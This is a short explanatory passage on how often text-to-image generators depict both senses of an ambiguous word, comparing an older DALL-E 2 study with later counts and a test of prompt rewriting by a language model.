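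The fall from 80% to 5% doesn't show that generators have improved, because single words rarely caused the problem in DALL-E 2 either. Only two of the 17 words in the older study produced both senses without added context. Testing for improvement would require giving newer generators the same prompts about stadiums and sports events.

A language model can settle on one sense of an ambiguous word by writing a longer prompt before the generator starts. In the one generator that Kaskov and colleagues tested this way, the longer prompts reduced the rate only from 5.5% to 5.0% by the crowd workers' count, although an automatic count showed a larger drop. They did not test autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece and may treat ambiguous words differently. There seems to be no published count for the generators released in 2026.
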